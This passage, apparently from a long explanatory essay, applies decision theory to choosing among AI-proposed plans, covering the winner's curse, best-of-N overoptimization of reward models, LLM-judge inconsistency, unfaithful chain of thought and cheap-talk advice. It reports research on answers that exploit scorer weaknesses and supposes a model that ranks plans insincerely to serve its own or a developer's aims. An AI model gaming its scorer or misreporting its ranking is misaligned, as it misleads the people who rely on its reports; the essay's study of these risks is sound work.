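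Suppose the council's model proposes a new design of flood barrier that no town has built and a conventional barrier that several neighbouring towns already use. On the model's scale, a typical plan scores 0 and true values have a variance of 1. The new design scores higher, but its score is much less reliable:

| Plan | Score | Standard deviation of error | Shrinkage factor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
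| New design | 3 | 2 | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Conventional barrier | 2 | 0.5 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 1.6 |

After the correction, the conventional barrier is ahead by a full point.

This kind of reversal matters more when there are more plans to choose from. Suppose five plans have errors like the new design's, five have errors like the conventional barrier's, and the true values of all ten come from the same prior. One of the poorly measured plans gets the top raw score about 78 percent of the time, although those plans are no better on average than the others. The top score averages 2.8, but the true value of the plan that gets it averages only about 0.8. If the council ranks by corrected scores instead, a well-measured plan comes first about 78 percent of the time, and the chosen plan is worth about 1.1 on average. So when some scores are less reliable than others, ranking plans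 by raw score leads to worse choices as well as disappointment.

### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim accepts that the correction works but asks where a chooser would get the probability distributions it needs. An organisation that makes many similar choices can estimate them from its own records. *SAGE* (2026) does this for a system that searches for better instructions to give a language model. It estimates that the average effect of a change is 1.02 percent, the spread of true effects around that average is 1.88 percent, and the typical measurement error is 3.05 percent. The shrinkage factor at that error is about 0.28, so a change that appeared to gain 5 percent would have a corrected gain of about 2.1 percent.

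A town that builds one flood barrier in a generation has no such records. It could use other towns' records, but few earlier projects resemble a novel design. The council may therefore have the least evidence about the plans whose scores need the largest correction. It also can't safely rely on the model's own estimate of how uncertain its scores are, because that estimate needs checking too.

The council can still check how much its choice depends on the missing numbers. In the example, the conventional barrier stays ahead as long as the standard deviation of the error in the new design's score is above about 0.94. The council therefore doesn't have to defend the figure of 2, only the weaker claim that the error for an untried design is at least that large. If the council also raised the prior mean, its estimate of what a typical plan is worth, from 0 to more than about 1.67, the new design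 would come out ahead again, because its score of 3 would shrink towards a much higher figure. When reasonable priors give different orders, the two plans remain unranked, just as A and B did when the probability of a severe winter was uncertain.

### Flaws that shrinkage does not remove

The correction assumes that a plan's score is equally likely to be too high or too low. A *systematic* flaw pushes scores in the same direction on every run. For example, a scorer that ignored cloud cover would always overrate plans that relied on an infrared weapon. If a crew measured the scorer's error by rerunning it and comparing the results, the runs would agree closely, so the crew would conclude that the scores were precise and hardly shrink them.

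A flaw that adds the same amount to every score is fairly harmless, because it doesn't change the ranking. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) give an example where every estimate is half a point too high and also has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. With four equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 1.53 points on average, of which 0.5 comes from the flaw and 1.03 from choosing the top estimate. With ten options, choosing the top estimate accounts for three-quarters of the shortfall. Flaws that favour some plans over others are more dangerous, because they can change which plan wins.

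Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also applied their method to 5,610 real choices of transport infrastructure projects between 2000 and 2014, each with up to 33 alternatives. In total, the chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. Only about 24 percent of the overrun came from systematic bias, such as optimism or deliberately low bids, which people often blame for overruns. The rest came from choosing the lowest estimates.

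To separate the two causes, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö needed the estimates for the rejected alternatives as well as the actual costs of the chosen ones. They note that few firms keep such records. Anyone who looks only at the chosen projects will tend to blame too much on bias. A council would make the same mistake if it found that its model's top plans had all fallen short of their scores and concluded that the model systematically scores plans too high. It should keep the scores of the plans it turned down. The 24 percent figure describes estimates for transport projects and can't be used to estimate how much of an AI scorer's error is systematic.

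Even a known flaw can be hard to remove. *Reward models*, which developers train on people's preferences to score answers, often favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one such bias shifts the selection pressure towards others. It tested two published length corrections on five reward models, measuring the link between length and score among answers to the same prompt. The winner is chosen from among these answers, and a correction can fail there even when it looks successful across a large pool of answers to different prompts.

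### When more candidates make the result worse

*Best-of-N selection* means generating N outputs from a model and keeping the one that a scoring system rates highest. Developers like it because it improves answers without retraining. By 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had shown that pushing a reward model's score far enough could make answers worse by a more trusted standard. Recent work is more precise about when this happens.

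Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, begin by lining up all the answers a model might give to one prompt in order of score. Write *u* for an answer's position in the line, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and Q(*u*) for the average true quality of answers at that position. Then:

average quality of the chosen answer = ∫ Q(*u*) × N × *u*^(N − 1) d*u*, taken from 0 to 1

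When N = 1, every position counts equally, but when N = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1 percent of answers. A scorer can therefore rank 99 percent of answers well and still lead to poor choices. More candidates can make the result worse only if Q turns downward somewhere, so that higher-scored answers are on average worse than slightly lower-scored ones. As N grows, a downturn closer to the top of the line can do harm.

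Whether Q turns downward depends on the scorer's errors. Gui and colleagues prove results for several kinds, assuming that true quality has an upper and a lower limit:

| Errors in the scores | Average quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for every answer | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with large errors more common than under a normal distribution | Rises, then levels off |
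| Heavy-tailed, with occasional enormous errors | Eventually falls back to that of a random pick |
| Normal, but with a wider spread for bad answers | Can fall below that of a random pick |

A plan can reach a very high score through quality, luck or both. If scoring errors are normally distributed, each further point of luck is much rarer than the one before, so an extreme score is strong evidence that quality helped. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. The most worrying case for AI-proposed plans is probably a scorer that is least reliable on bad plans, perhaps because its developers trained it mostly on sensible ones. With enough plans to choose from, bad ones will then win by luck.

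Gui and colleagues then looked for downturns in real data from 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. The four top-scored answers out of 32 were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, all on a set of programming problems. With one reward model, InternLM2-7B, the top-scored program out of 32 was 17 percentage points less likely to be correct than one picked at random. Another, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and was 6 points worse with 32. The answers come from a public collection released in 2024, so current scorers may behave differently.

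To predict this problem from the same data, the researchers used half of each task to measure how good the top-scored answers were, which they call *tail calibration*. If those answers were worse than average, they limited the number of candidates, N, and tested that limit on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on the six flagged pairs, but by less than 1 point over all 65 pairs.

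Tail calibration predicted very well where a limit would help, but so did an ordinary measure of how often the reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one, and the difference between them was too small to be conclusive. The spread of the scores alone predicted worse than guessing. A chooser therefore needs some plans whose true quality is known, which are easy to get for programs that pass or fail tests but much harder to get for flood defences. A successful check covers only menus up to the size tested. In the simulations, one heavy-tailed kind of error produced no decline up to N = 512, although the theory implies that one must come eventually.

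### Marking down unusual answers

If extreme scores often come from answers the scorer doesn't understand, a chooser could lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built such a *pessimistic* version of best-of-N. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal processing of typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it saw in training, so its prediction error measures how unusual an answer is:

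pessimistic score = reward model's score − penalty strength × prediction error

The experiments used a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to generate up to 512 answers per question. The network learned from only one of the three test sets, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of N and then at N = 512:

| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
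|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems. The last column shows that on the two harder sets, picking the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model's scores, with or without the penalty. So the experiment shows that the penalty helped a weak scorer, but not how much it would add to a strong one.

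Pessimism lowers even a poor score if it is unreliable, whereas shrinkage would raise that score towards the average. The council would also have to choose how large a penalty to apply, and its choice could change which design leads. Subtracting the full standard deviation of each error from its barrier scores would put the conventional design ahead by 1.5 to 1, but subtracting half of it would put the new design ahead by 2 to 1.75. Yu and colleagues could compare several penalty strengths on GSM8K because they knew the correct answers, but a council choosing a barrier doesn't know the correct answer.

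The penalty also has a drawback for people who want new ideas. An answer can be unusual because it exploits a weakness in the scorer or because it is original, and prediction error doesn't distinguish between the two. This hardly matters on a mathematics test, where a typical answer is often correct. But in a list of AI-proposed plans, a strong penalty would tend to remove the unfamiliar ones first, and those are part of the list's appeal.

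### Keeping whatever scores better

The inflation can build up when a model proposes changes repeatedly and the chooser keeps each one that scores better than the current version, but a single proposal is enough to cause it. Suppose a change does slight harm, equal to one standard deviation of the measurement error. The measurement is unbiased, but the chooser adopts the change only when error makes it appear to help. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate that in those cases the measured gain exceeds the true effect by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.

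Their experiments let Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. The researchers also scored the results on 600 questions not used in the selection. In the early runs, most first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction helped on at least one task, but after that only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were improvements.

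A *pre-registered* study, with hypotheses fixed in advance, then tested four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. When the system chose among rewrites using 16 questions, its final score on those questions exceeded its accuracy on the separate set by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by about half a point, a change within the margin of error.

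GEPA, an established tool that evolves instructions for language models, had the same problem. When it chose among candidates using 16 questions, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, but the real gain was 19.2. On the banking task, it reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was about 1.

Hu and Tang tested three more cautious acceptance rules: a version of the Bayesian correction, a rule that made the winner pass a second test, and a standard significance test. Over whole runs, none beat simply keeping whatever scored better. The Bayesian rule ended about 2 points behind, and the significance test missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on the question-sorting task because it rejected too many useful changes. These results come from short instructions and fairly small models, but they suggest that a correction that is right for one decision won't necessarily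 improve a long series of them.

Correcting the reported gain was much easier. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth as many evaluations as the run itself. That error is still about as large as many of the gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

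Measuring the selected plan honestly shows how good it is, but can't replace a poor selection with a better one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, therefore propose choosing with the later test in mind. They look for rules for assigning treatments to people that have a high expected benefit and are also likely to pass a significance test against current practice. The rule most likely to pass makes small changes to current practice, and beyond that point any increase in expected benefit lowers the chance of passing. A council could use this method for a decision it makes many times a winter, such as which roads to grit first, but the method would be of little use for the bridge, which the council will repair only once.

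## When to trust one model's ranking without its reasons

A model can score every plan too high and still put the plans in the right order. The town council might therefore ignore the scores and adopt whichever of plans A, B, C and D the model ranks first. Adopting the model's judgment without checking its reasons is called *deference*. People regularly defer to doctors and accountants, often sensibly.

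### The argument for deference

The case for deferring to a model has four premises:

1. The model predicts the plans' consequences better than the council does.
2. The model ranks the plans by the council's values.
3. The model reports its ranking sincerely.
4. The council knows nothing relevant that the model lacks.

If all four premises are true, the council should adopt the plan that the model ranks first, because overruling the model would mean replacing a better forecast with a worse one. The argument holds even if the council doesn't know the model's reasons, but not knowing them makes the premises harder to check.

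A model may misreport its ranking on purpose, but even a sincere ranking may come from poor forecasts, the wrong values or missing information.

### Does the model predict better?

Philosophers have long asked how a layperson can recognise an expert. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways for a layperson to decide whom to believe when experts disagree, either by trying to settle the question personally or by assessing how reliable the experts are. The first is unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage.

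Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes the route of assessing reliability. He points out that a layperson can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have grounds for thinking that the expert has good ones. The council needs grounds of this kind. Goldman lists five possible sources of them, which carry over to a model's ranking fairly well:

| Goldman's source of evidence | Equivalent for a bare ranking |
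|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | None, because the model gives only the order |
| Agreement from other experts | Rankings from other models |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Published tests of the model |
| The experts' interests and biases | Who built, sold and tested the model |
| The experts' track records | How the model's earlier advice turned out |

Published tests may not show whether a model's ranking can be trusted. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of studies claiming that AI outperformed clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of those studies had a design that could support the claim. The DASH-3 trial is also limited here because it measured whether plans were viable, not whether the tool put the best one first.

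A council should also give more weight to a test run by someone who isn't selling the model. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors.

Goldman thinks that a track record may be the best evidence. A layperson can check one without already knowing the right answers, because some questions that only an expert can answer today will be easy for anyone later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others don't. The evidence is stronger when many answers were possible, as with the steps needed to land a spacecraft on the moon, because a lucky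 guess is then unlikely.

For the winter budget, this evidence would accumulate slowly. By spring, the council will know whether the winter was severe, but it will have carried out only one plan and won't see how the others would have done. It can check the model's forecasts more directly than its rankings. Even so, suppose the model keeps putting the probability of a severe winter at 0.4 when it is really 0.55, which would make B the best plan. The council would need roughly 40 winters before the gap was twice the typical random fluctuation. Records from other towns would help, though less if they all had the same winters. A military crew that works through 20 problems in an hour can build a record much faster.

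Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that comparing AI with human experts, which some philosophers resist, doesn't have to show that AI is an expert. They argue that AI can be a source of authority even if it isn't an expert, and that it may be both an instrument and an expert. The council doesn't need to settle this dispute to assess the premise about prediction. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. Its owner learns how far to trust it by comparing the predictions with the actual times, and the council can do the same with a model's forecasts.

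### Replacing the council's opinion or adding to it

Even if the council accepts that the model predicts better, it must decide what to do with its own opinion. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the view that the output of a reliable AI system should entirely replace the user's own reasons, which he calls *AI preemptionism*. The main argument for it, from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, is that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will do best by following it every time, because giving your own view any weight risks lowering your accuracy.

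Trusting the model's ranking works for a simple choice between two plans. If the model picks the better plan 90 percent of the time and the council 70 percent, with independent errors, the model is right in about 79 percent of their disagreements. A council that sometimes overruled the model would do worse than one that always deferred to it, unless it could tell which disagreements it was likely to be right about.

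The argument fails for numerical estimates such as the probability of a severe winter. Suppose that the model's estimate and the council's are both right on average, that their errors are independent, and that the council's typical error is twice as large. An average that gives the model 80 percent of the weight has an error variance 20 percent lower than the model's estimate alone, while a plain average has one 25 percent higher. Adding a less accurate estimate can therefore improve a more accurate one, but only if it gets roughly the right weight.

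Lange objects to preemptionism on other grounds. Users may assume that an AI system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. AI systems also lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal when a human expert is struggling. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left without any reasons for it. Lange's alternative is to treat the AI's output as one reason among others. He proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

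- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice, this is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, because outside these four situations the user defers, and a weaker but independent opinion cannot shift the result even a little. The procedure is still useful to the council because it can investigate each condition without knowing the model's reasons. For example, it might find that a model that forecasts national weather well has never been tested on a single river valley.

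### Does the ranking follow the council's values?

A model with excellent forecasts can still rank the plans by the wrong values. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) considers how well AI could predict someone's preferences, assuming that it draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist. Prediction is easiest when the options are alike. A streaming service can learn a viewer's taste from many choices between films, but there are few records of people choosing between watching a film and cleaning the bathroom. Road repairs and flood barriers are also very different, so a model may learn little from the council's past choices about how it would trade one for the other.

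Data about other people's values are hard to use because the ends of a utility scale are arbitrary. The council could not use the value of 80 that another town gave its flood barrier until it had matched two points on that town's scale with two on its own. Villiger doubts that such matching points exist. Ratings in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", are easier to use.

Choices alone don't reveal parity, so a model may also treat an open choice as a settled preference. If someone finds tennis and soccer on a par but commits to tennis, a model trained on their choices would rank tennis first without indicating that they could have chosen either. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag likely cases of parity, such as when two values differ in kind and neither dominates the other.

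Villiger also takes from Sharadin the worry that a recommendation system can become more accurate by changing people's preferences. Viewers who keep watching the films a service suggests may come to like that type of film. A council that took the same model's advice every winter might come to care more about roads. The ranking would then match the council's values partly because the model had shaped them.

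### What the order A, C, B, D conveys

Suppose that the model returns the order A, C, B, D and nothing else. If it used the council's payoffs and ranked the plans by expected utility, the council can work backwards to the probability behind the ranking:

A above C: 100 − 100*p* > 45, so *p* < 0.55

C above B: 45 > 100*p*, so *p* < 0.45

B above D: 100*p* > 40 − 10*p*, so *p* > 4/11, or about 0.36

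All three hold only when *p* is between about 0.36 and 0.45, and Plan A is best throughout that range. The council's own evidence placed *p* anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, which left A and B unranked. If the council trusts the model's forecast, it can therefore choose A based only on the model's ranking of the four plans.

Other orders would imply other probabilities:

| Ranking | Implied probability of a severe winter |
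|---|---|
| A, C, D, B | Below 0.36 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.36 to 0.45 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| B, C, A, D | 0.55 to 0.67 |
| B, C, D, A | Above 0.67 |

The council can also learn from the lower places in the ranking. If it knew only that A came first, it could infer that *p* was below 0.5 but not how far below. If the full order is A, C, B, D, the model's forecast would have to be too low by at least 0.05 before B became the better choice, and if the order is A, C, D, B, by almost 0.14.

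Four plans can be ranked in 24 orders, and a model that maximises expected utility with the council's payoffs cannot produce the 18 missing from the table. Any order with D above C contradicts those payoffs. An order with C first means the model used different payoffs or a different rule. For instance, gamma-maximin gives C, A, D, B over the council's range.

The council can therefore use the ranking as a rough check on whether the model shares its values. The check is weak, since a random order would pass a quarter of the time and a model with different values can also pass. Suppose the model gives the riverside houses less weight and values plan B in a severe winter at 80 instead of 100. The order A, C, B, D then fits any probability of a severe winter from about 0.44 to 0.55. If the model's forecast is 0.52, it scores A at 48 and B at 41.6 and puts A first. By the council's payoffs, B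 is better by 52 to 48.

The council would wrongly conclude from that ranking that the forecast was between 0.36 and 0.45, and it would choose the wrong plan. The council cannot infer a range for *p* from the order without knowing which payoffs the model used. It can reduce this problem by including its own payoff table in the request, provided the model uses the table.

### What the council may know and the model may not

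Now suppose the council shares the model's payoffs and trusts the implied range of 0.36 to 0.45 for the probability of a severe winter. A lock-keeper then reports that the river is unusually high for the time of year, which is twice as common before severe winters as before mild ones. If the model did not have this information, the council should double the odds of a severe winter. This raises the range to roughly 0.53 to 0.62, and B is now the best plan throughout that range.

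If the model had already taken the river level into account, doubling the odds would count the same evidence twice, and the council should stay with A. The council would also double-count the evidence if the river was high only because of heavy rain that the model already knew about. The bare ranking is the same in all these cases. The council could learn which case it was in from one accurate sentence by the model about the river. That information is probably one of the most useful things the council loses when it can't use the model's reasons.

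Without the model's reasons, the council has to judge what information the model is likely to have had. It may well have lacked a lock-keeper's remark from last week, but it is unlikely to have lacked a published flood map. The strength of the evidence matters too. If high water were only 1.2 times as common before severe winters, A would remain the best plan across the whole range, even if the model had no information about the river.

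### How consistent are a model's rankings?

Working backwards from a ranking makes sense only if the model would give much the same ranking again. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, judge other models' answers to a standard set of instructions, comparing two answers at a time and picking the better one. They looked for circles in which the judge preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

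GPT-4-Turbo produced such circles on 4 to 8 percent of the instructions, depending on which three models' answers it was comparing. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21 to 23 percent. GPT-4-Turbo's circles were most common when the three models performed about equally well.

The order in which the judge saw the two answers partly caused these circles. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96 percent of the instructions. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For GPT-4-Turbo, this reduced circles by 17 to 44 percent compared with showing each pair once in a random order. Some circles remained even on instructions where order didn't affect any verdict.

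Rankings can also depend on the *baseline*, a fixed candidate that the judge compares with all the others. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models held the same position in every ranking. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61 percent of the models. A council could have this problem if it asked a model to rank plans by how much each improves on last year's budget, because a different baseline might give a different order.

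The researchers recommend comparing every candidate with every other one, then fitting a *Bradley–Terry model*, which estimates a strength for each candidate and makes a win more likely as the gap in strength grows. The resulting rankings came slightly closer to one based on people's preferences, with correlation rising from 95.0 to 96.4 percent on one measure and from 82.1 to 86.3 percent on another. Ten plans would need 45 comparisons, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders. The method produces a ranking even when the judge's verdicts form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a council that used it should check for cycles first.

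Changing the judge's instructions did not solve the problem. A structured checklist slightly reduced circular rankings. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more circular rankings. Letting it declare ties increased both order sensitivity and circular rankings.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68 percent, for a later judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of all answers that belong to some circle among the answers to the same question. The method also records a tie whenever the verdict on a pair changes with the order in which the two answers are shown. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, a single such tie between X and Z puts all three in a circle. The two studies' percentages therefore can't be compared directly, but the higher figure suggests that many plans on a long list may have no firm place in the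 ranking.

These judges are old, and current models may be more consistent, although Chawla and colleagues also found circles in the choices of open-weight models in 2026. How much a circle matters depends on its cause. If three plans are nearly equal in value, the choice among them matters little. But if the judge compared one pair mainly on cost and another mainly on safety, the plans could be as different as the two bridge repairs.

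A single verdict can also hide how unsure the judge is. When a language model gives a score out of nine, it first assigns a probability to each possible score, but the user normally sees only one score. Suppose that plan X has a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of a 3, while plan Y is certain to get a 6. X has the higher most likely score, 7 against 6, but Y has the higher average, 6 against 5.4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods in 120 tests, and the average was more accurate in 92.

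### Why a consistent ranking can still be wrong

A model can make the same mistake on every run. If it always estimated the probability of a severe winter as 0.3, it would rank the plans A, C, D, B each time, even if the true probability was 0.6 and B was the best plan.

A judge model can become much more consistent while its agreement with people barely improves. In the ELSPR experiments, researchers trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, first with all of them and then without the ones that caused circles. The share of answers caught in circles fell from 64 to 50 percent, but the judge's agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. There may have been little room for improvement, since people judging such answers agree with one another only about 66 percent of the time.

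So if the order changes from run to run, the council has a reason not to rely on the ranking. But a stable order doesn't make the premises about forecasts, values and missing information any more certain.

### Do stated reasons match the ranking?

Many models give reasons, and the council might hope to use them to check the premises. These reasons are often a *chain of thought*, which is text that a model generates before its final answer. Lack and colleagues explain that this text feeds into the answer and often makes it more accurate, but that researchers dispute whether it describes the process that produced the answer. They cite several studies in which it sometimes did not. Users also may not see the full text, because some products show only a summary written by a smaller model or a label such as "evaluating".

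Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons. Their paper is a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and this advice seems too strong for a council choosing a plan. If the model writes that plan B's barriers need a pump the town doesn't own, the council can check the pump store. If the claim is true, it counts against B whether or not it affected the ranking. The council goes wrong only if it treats the model's explanation as evidence of how the model ranked the plans.

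Wang and colleagues found that writing out reasons can change a judge's verdict. On one test set, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores for an answer, rescaled to 0–1, averaged 0.103 when it scored directly and 0.039 when it explained itself first. They think the judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. When they used average scores, judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 tests.

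Explanations helped in some other settings. Small models asked to pick the better of two answers, without scoring them, often did much worse if they didn't reason first. Together, the results suggest that an explanation can actually cause a verdict and still make it seem more certain than it should.

Simple arithmetic can expose some mismatches between a model's ranking and its explanation. Suppose the model returns A, C, B, D, with an explanation that puts the chance of a severe winter at only 20 percent. With the council's payoffs, that probability would have put D above B. The ranking must have come from a different probability, different payoffs or a different rule, so the council should not rely on the explanation. An explanation that passes this test could still be false, since any stated probability from 0.37 to 0.44 would fit the same order.

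### How people use machine advice

The deference argument concerns how much weight a ranking deserves, but people may give it more or less. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of how people revise their judgments about everyday moral dilemmas after getting advice. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both. In the second, participants interacted with a real language model, and its persuasiveness did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they thought it was.

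This result is discouraging for Goldman's approach, because the participants seem to have ignored what he considers perhaps the best evidence. It also fits poorly with Lack and colleagues' argument that humanlike language makes an AI system seem capable of judgment, and that people then defer to it because they see it as superior to themselves. In the second study, at least, higher perceived trustworthiness didn't make the advice more persuasive.

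The third study varied the model's reasons. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, and obviously absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. A council might therefore be swayed as easily by an unexplained ranking as by a well-argued one. However, the studies used everyday moral dilemmas, which differ from flood planning. These dilemmas also often have no agreed answer, so the studies can't show how often people accept advice that is plainly wrong.

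Lack and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased trust even when their content was random. That seems to conflict with the finding about absurd reasons, but the difference may be whether people can notice the flaw. Most adults can spot a ridiculous argument about a family quarrel, but fewer could spot a faulty one about river hydraulics. The errors in the DASH-2 plans were subtle even to military staff.

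In military and other high-stakes settings, people may often accept wrong advice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. The figure is second-hand, and rates probably vary a lot with the task, the time available and the person's training, so it is more useful as evidence that the problem is common than as an estimate for any particular crew.

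Accepting fewer of a model's recommendations can make a crew's choices worse. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 choices between two plans, and a crew accepts 70 percent of its wrong recommendations, so it catches three of the ten errors. If the crew also overrules five of the 90 correct recommendations, it ends up with 88 correct choices, two fewer than if it had accepted everything. To know whether its checking helps, a crew has to count the good recommendations it rejected as well as the bad ones it caught.

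## Proposals from a model whose aims may differ

The argument for deference holds only if the model reports its ranking sincerely. If it instead ranks plans to serve its own aims, the choice becomes a game between a proposer, which knows more, and a chooser, who has the final say. Economists have studied such games for decades, often with company divisions and regulated firms in mind.

Their models assume a proposer with stable aims that picks the message or plan that best serves them. Whether a given AI system fits this assumption is an empirical question, and the answer may vary between systems and even between prompts. A language model with no lasting aims of its own may still serve someone else's, such as those of a developer that also sells flood barriers. Below, "the model wants" is shorthand for the assumption that its outputs best serve some such aim.

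### Advice that nobody can check

*Cheap talk* is communication that requires no sacrifice from the sender and that the receiver can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an adviser whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's will in effect report only which of several intervals contains the truth.

Suppose the council must decide what share of its budget to spend on flood defence. The right share depends on the state of the river, which only the model can assess. The council initially considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely to be right. Its loss is the square of its error, so missing by 10 points is four times as bad as missing by 5. The model's loss has the same form but is lowest at a share 5 points above the right one. Both sides know all this.

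If the council believed every figure, the model would add 5 points to the true one. If the council expected this and subtracted 5, the model would do better by adding 10, so the council can't trust exact figures. It can still trust vague messages, because exaggerating would overshoot the model's target. Suppose the council will spend 30 percent if it hears "medium" and 73 percent if it hears "high". When the right share is 40 percent, the model's target is 45, which is closer to 30 than to 73, so the model reports "medium".

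To find intervals that work, put the scale from 0 to 1 and write *b* for the difference in aims. The council responds to each message by choosing the middle of the interval. If the truth lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the model must be indifferent between the two middles, so the share it wants, which is *b* above the boundary, has to be halfway between them. This requires each interval to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the resulting formulas for *N* intervals:

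length of first interval = (1 − 2*b* × *N* × (*N* − 1)) ÷ *N*

largest possible *N* = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up

The second formula follows from the first, because the first interval must have a positive length. With *b* = 1/20, it gives 2.70, which rounds up to three messages:

| Message | Share the river calls for | Share the council spends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 13 percent | 7 percent |
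| Medium | 13 to 47 percent | 30 percent |
| High | 47 to 100 percent | 73 percent |

The council's typical error falls from 29 points with no advice to 13. "High" is the vaguest message because the model has an incentive to exaggerate upwards. A difference in aims of 0.01 would allow seven messages, and a difference of 0.12 only two. At 0.25 or more there is only one, so the council learns nothing. These message counts are upper limits, since the council might ignore the model, in which case the model gains nothing by sending informative messages.

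### Why a finer ranking adds nothing

Asking the model to rank a hundred possible shares, instead of choosing one of three words, would not give the council more information it could use. Any extra distinction that changed the council's decision would amount to a fourth interval, and a difference of 1/20 allows only three. If the council reacted to small differences in the order, the model would return whichever order moved spending towards the share that best fit its aims.

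The ranking of plans A, B, C and D has the same weakness. The council could infer a narrow range for the probability *p* of a severe winter from that order only because it trusted the model to be sincere. Suppose the model puts extra weight on flood protection and ranks B above A once *p* is above 0.45, whereas the council should switch at 0.5. When *p* is 0.46, the model can return B, A, C, D. A sincere model with the council's payoffs would give that order only when *p* is between 0.50 and 0.55. At 0.46, those payoffs favour A by 54 to 46.

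If B is ranked first, a council that knows about the bias can infer only that *p* is at least 0.45, and it can't learn anything reliable from the lower places. If it considered every value from 0.2 to 0.6 equally likely beforehand, it should still adopt B, because *p* now averages 0.525 over the remaining range of 0.45 to 0.6.

All this concerns claims that the council can't check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. The council should therefore ask for evidence it can verify, such as river-gauge readings, and it may reasonably treat a missing reading as bad news.

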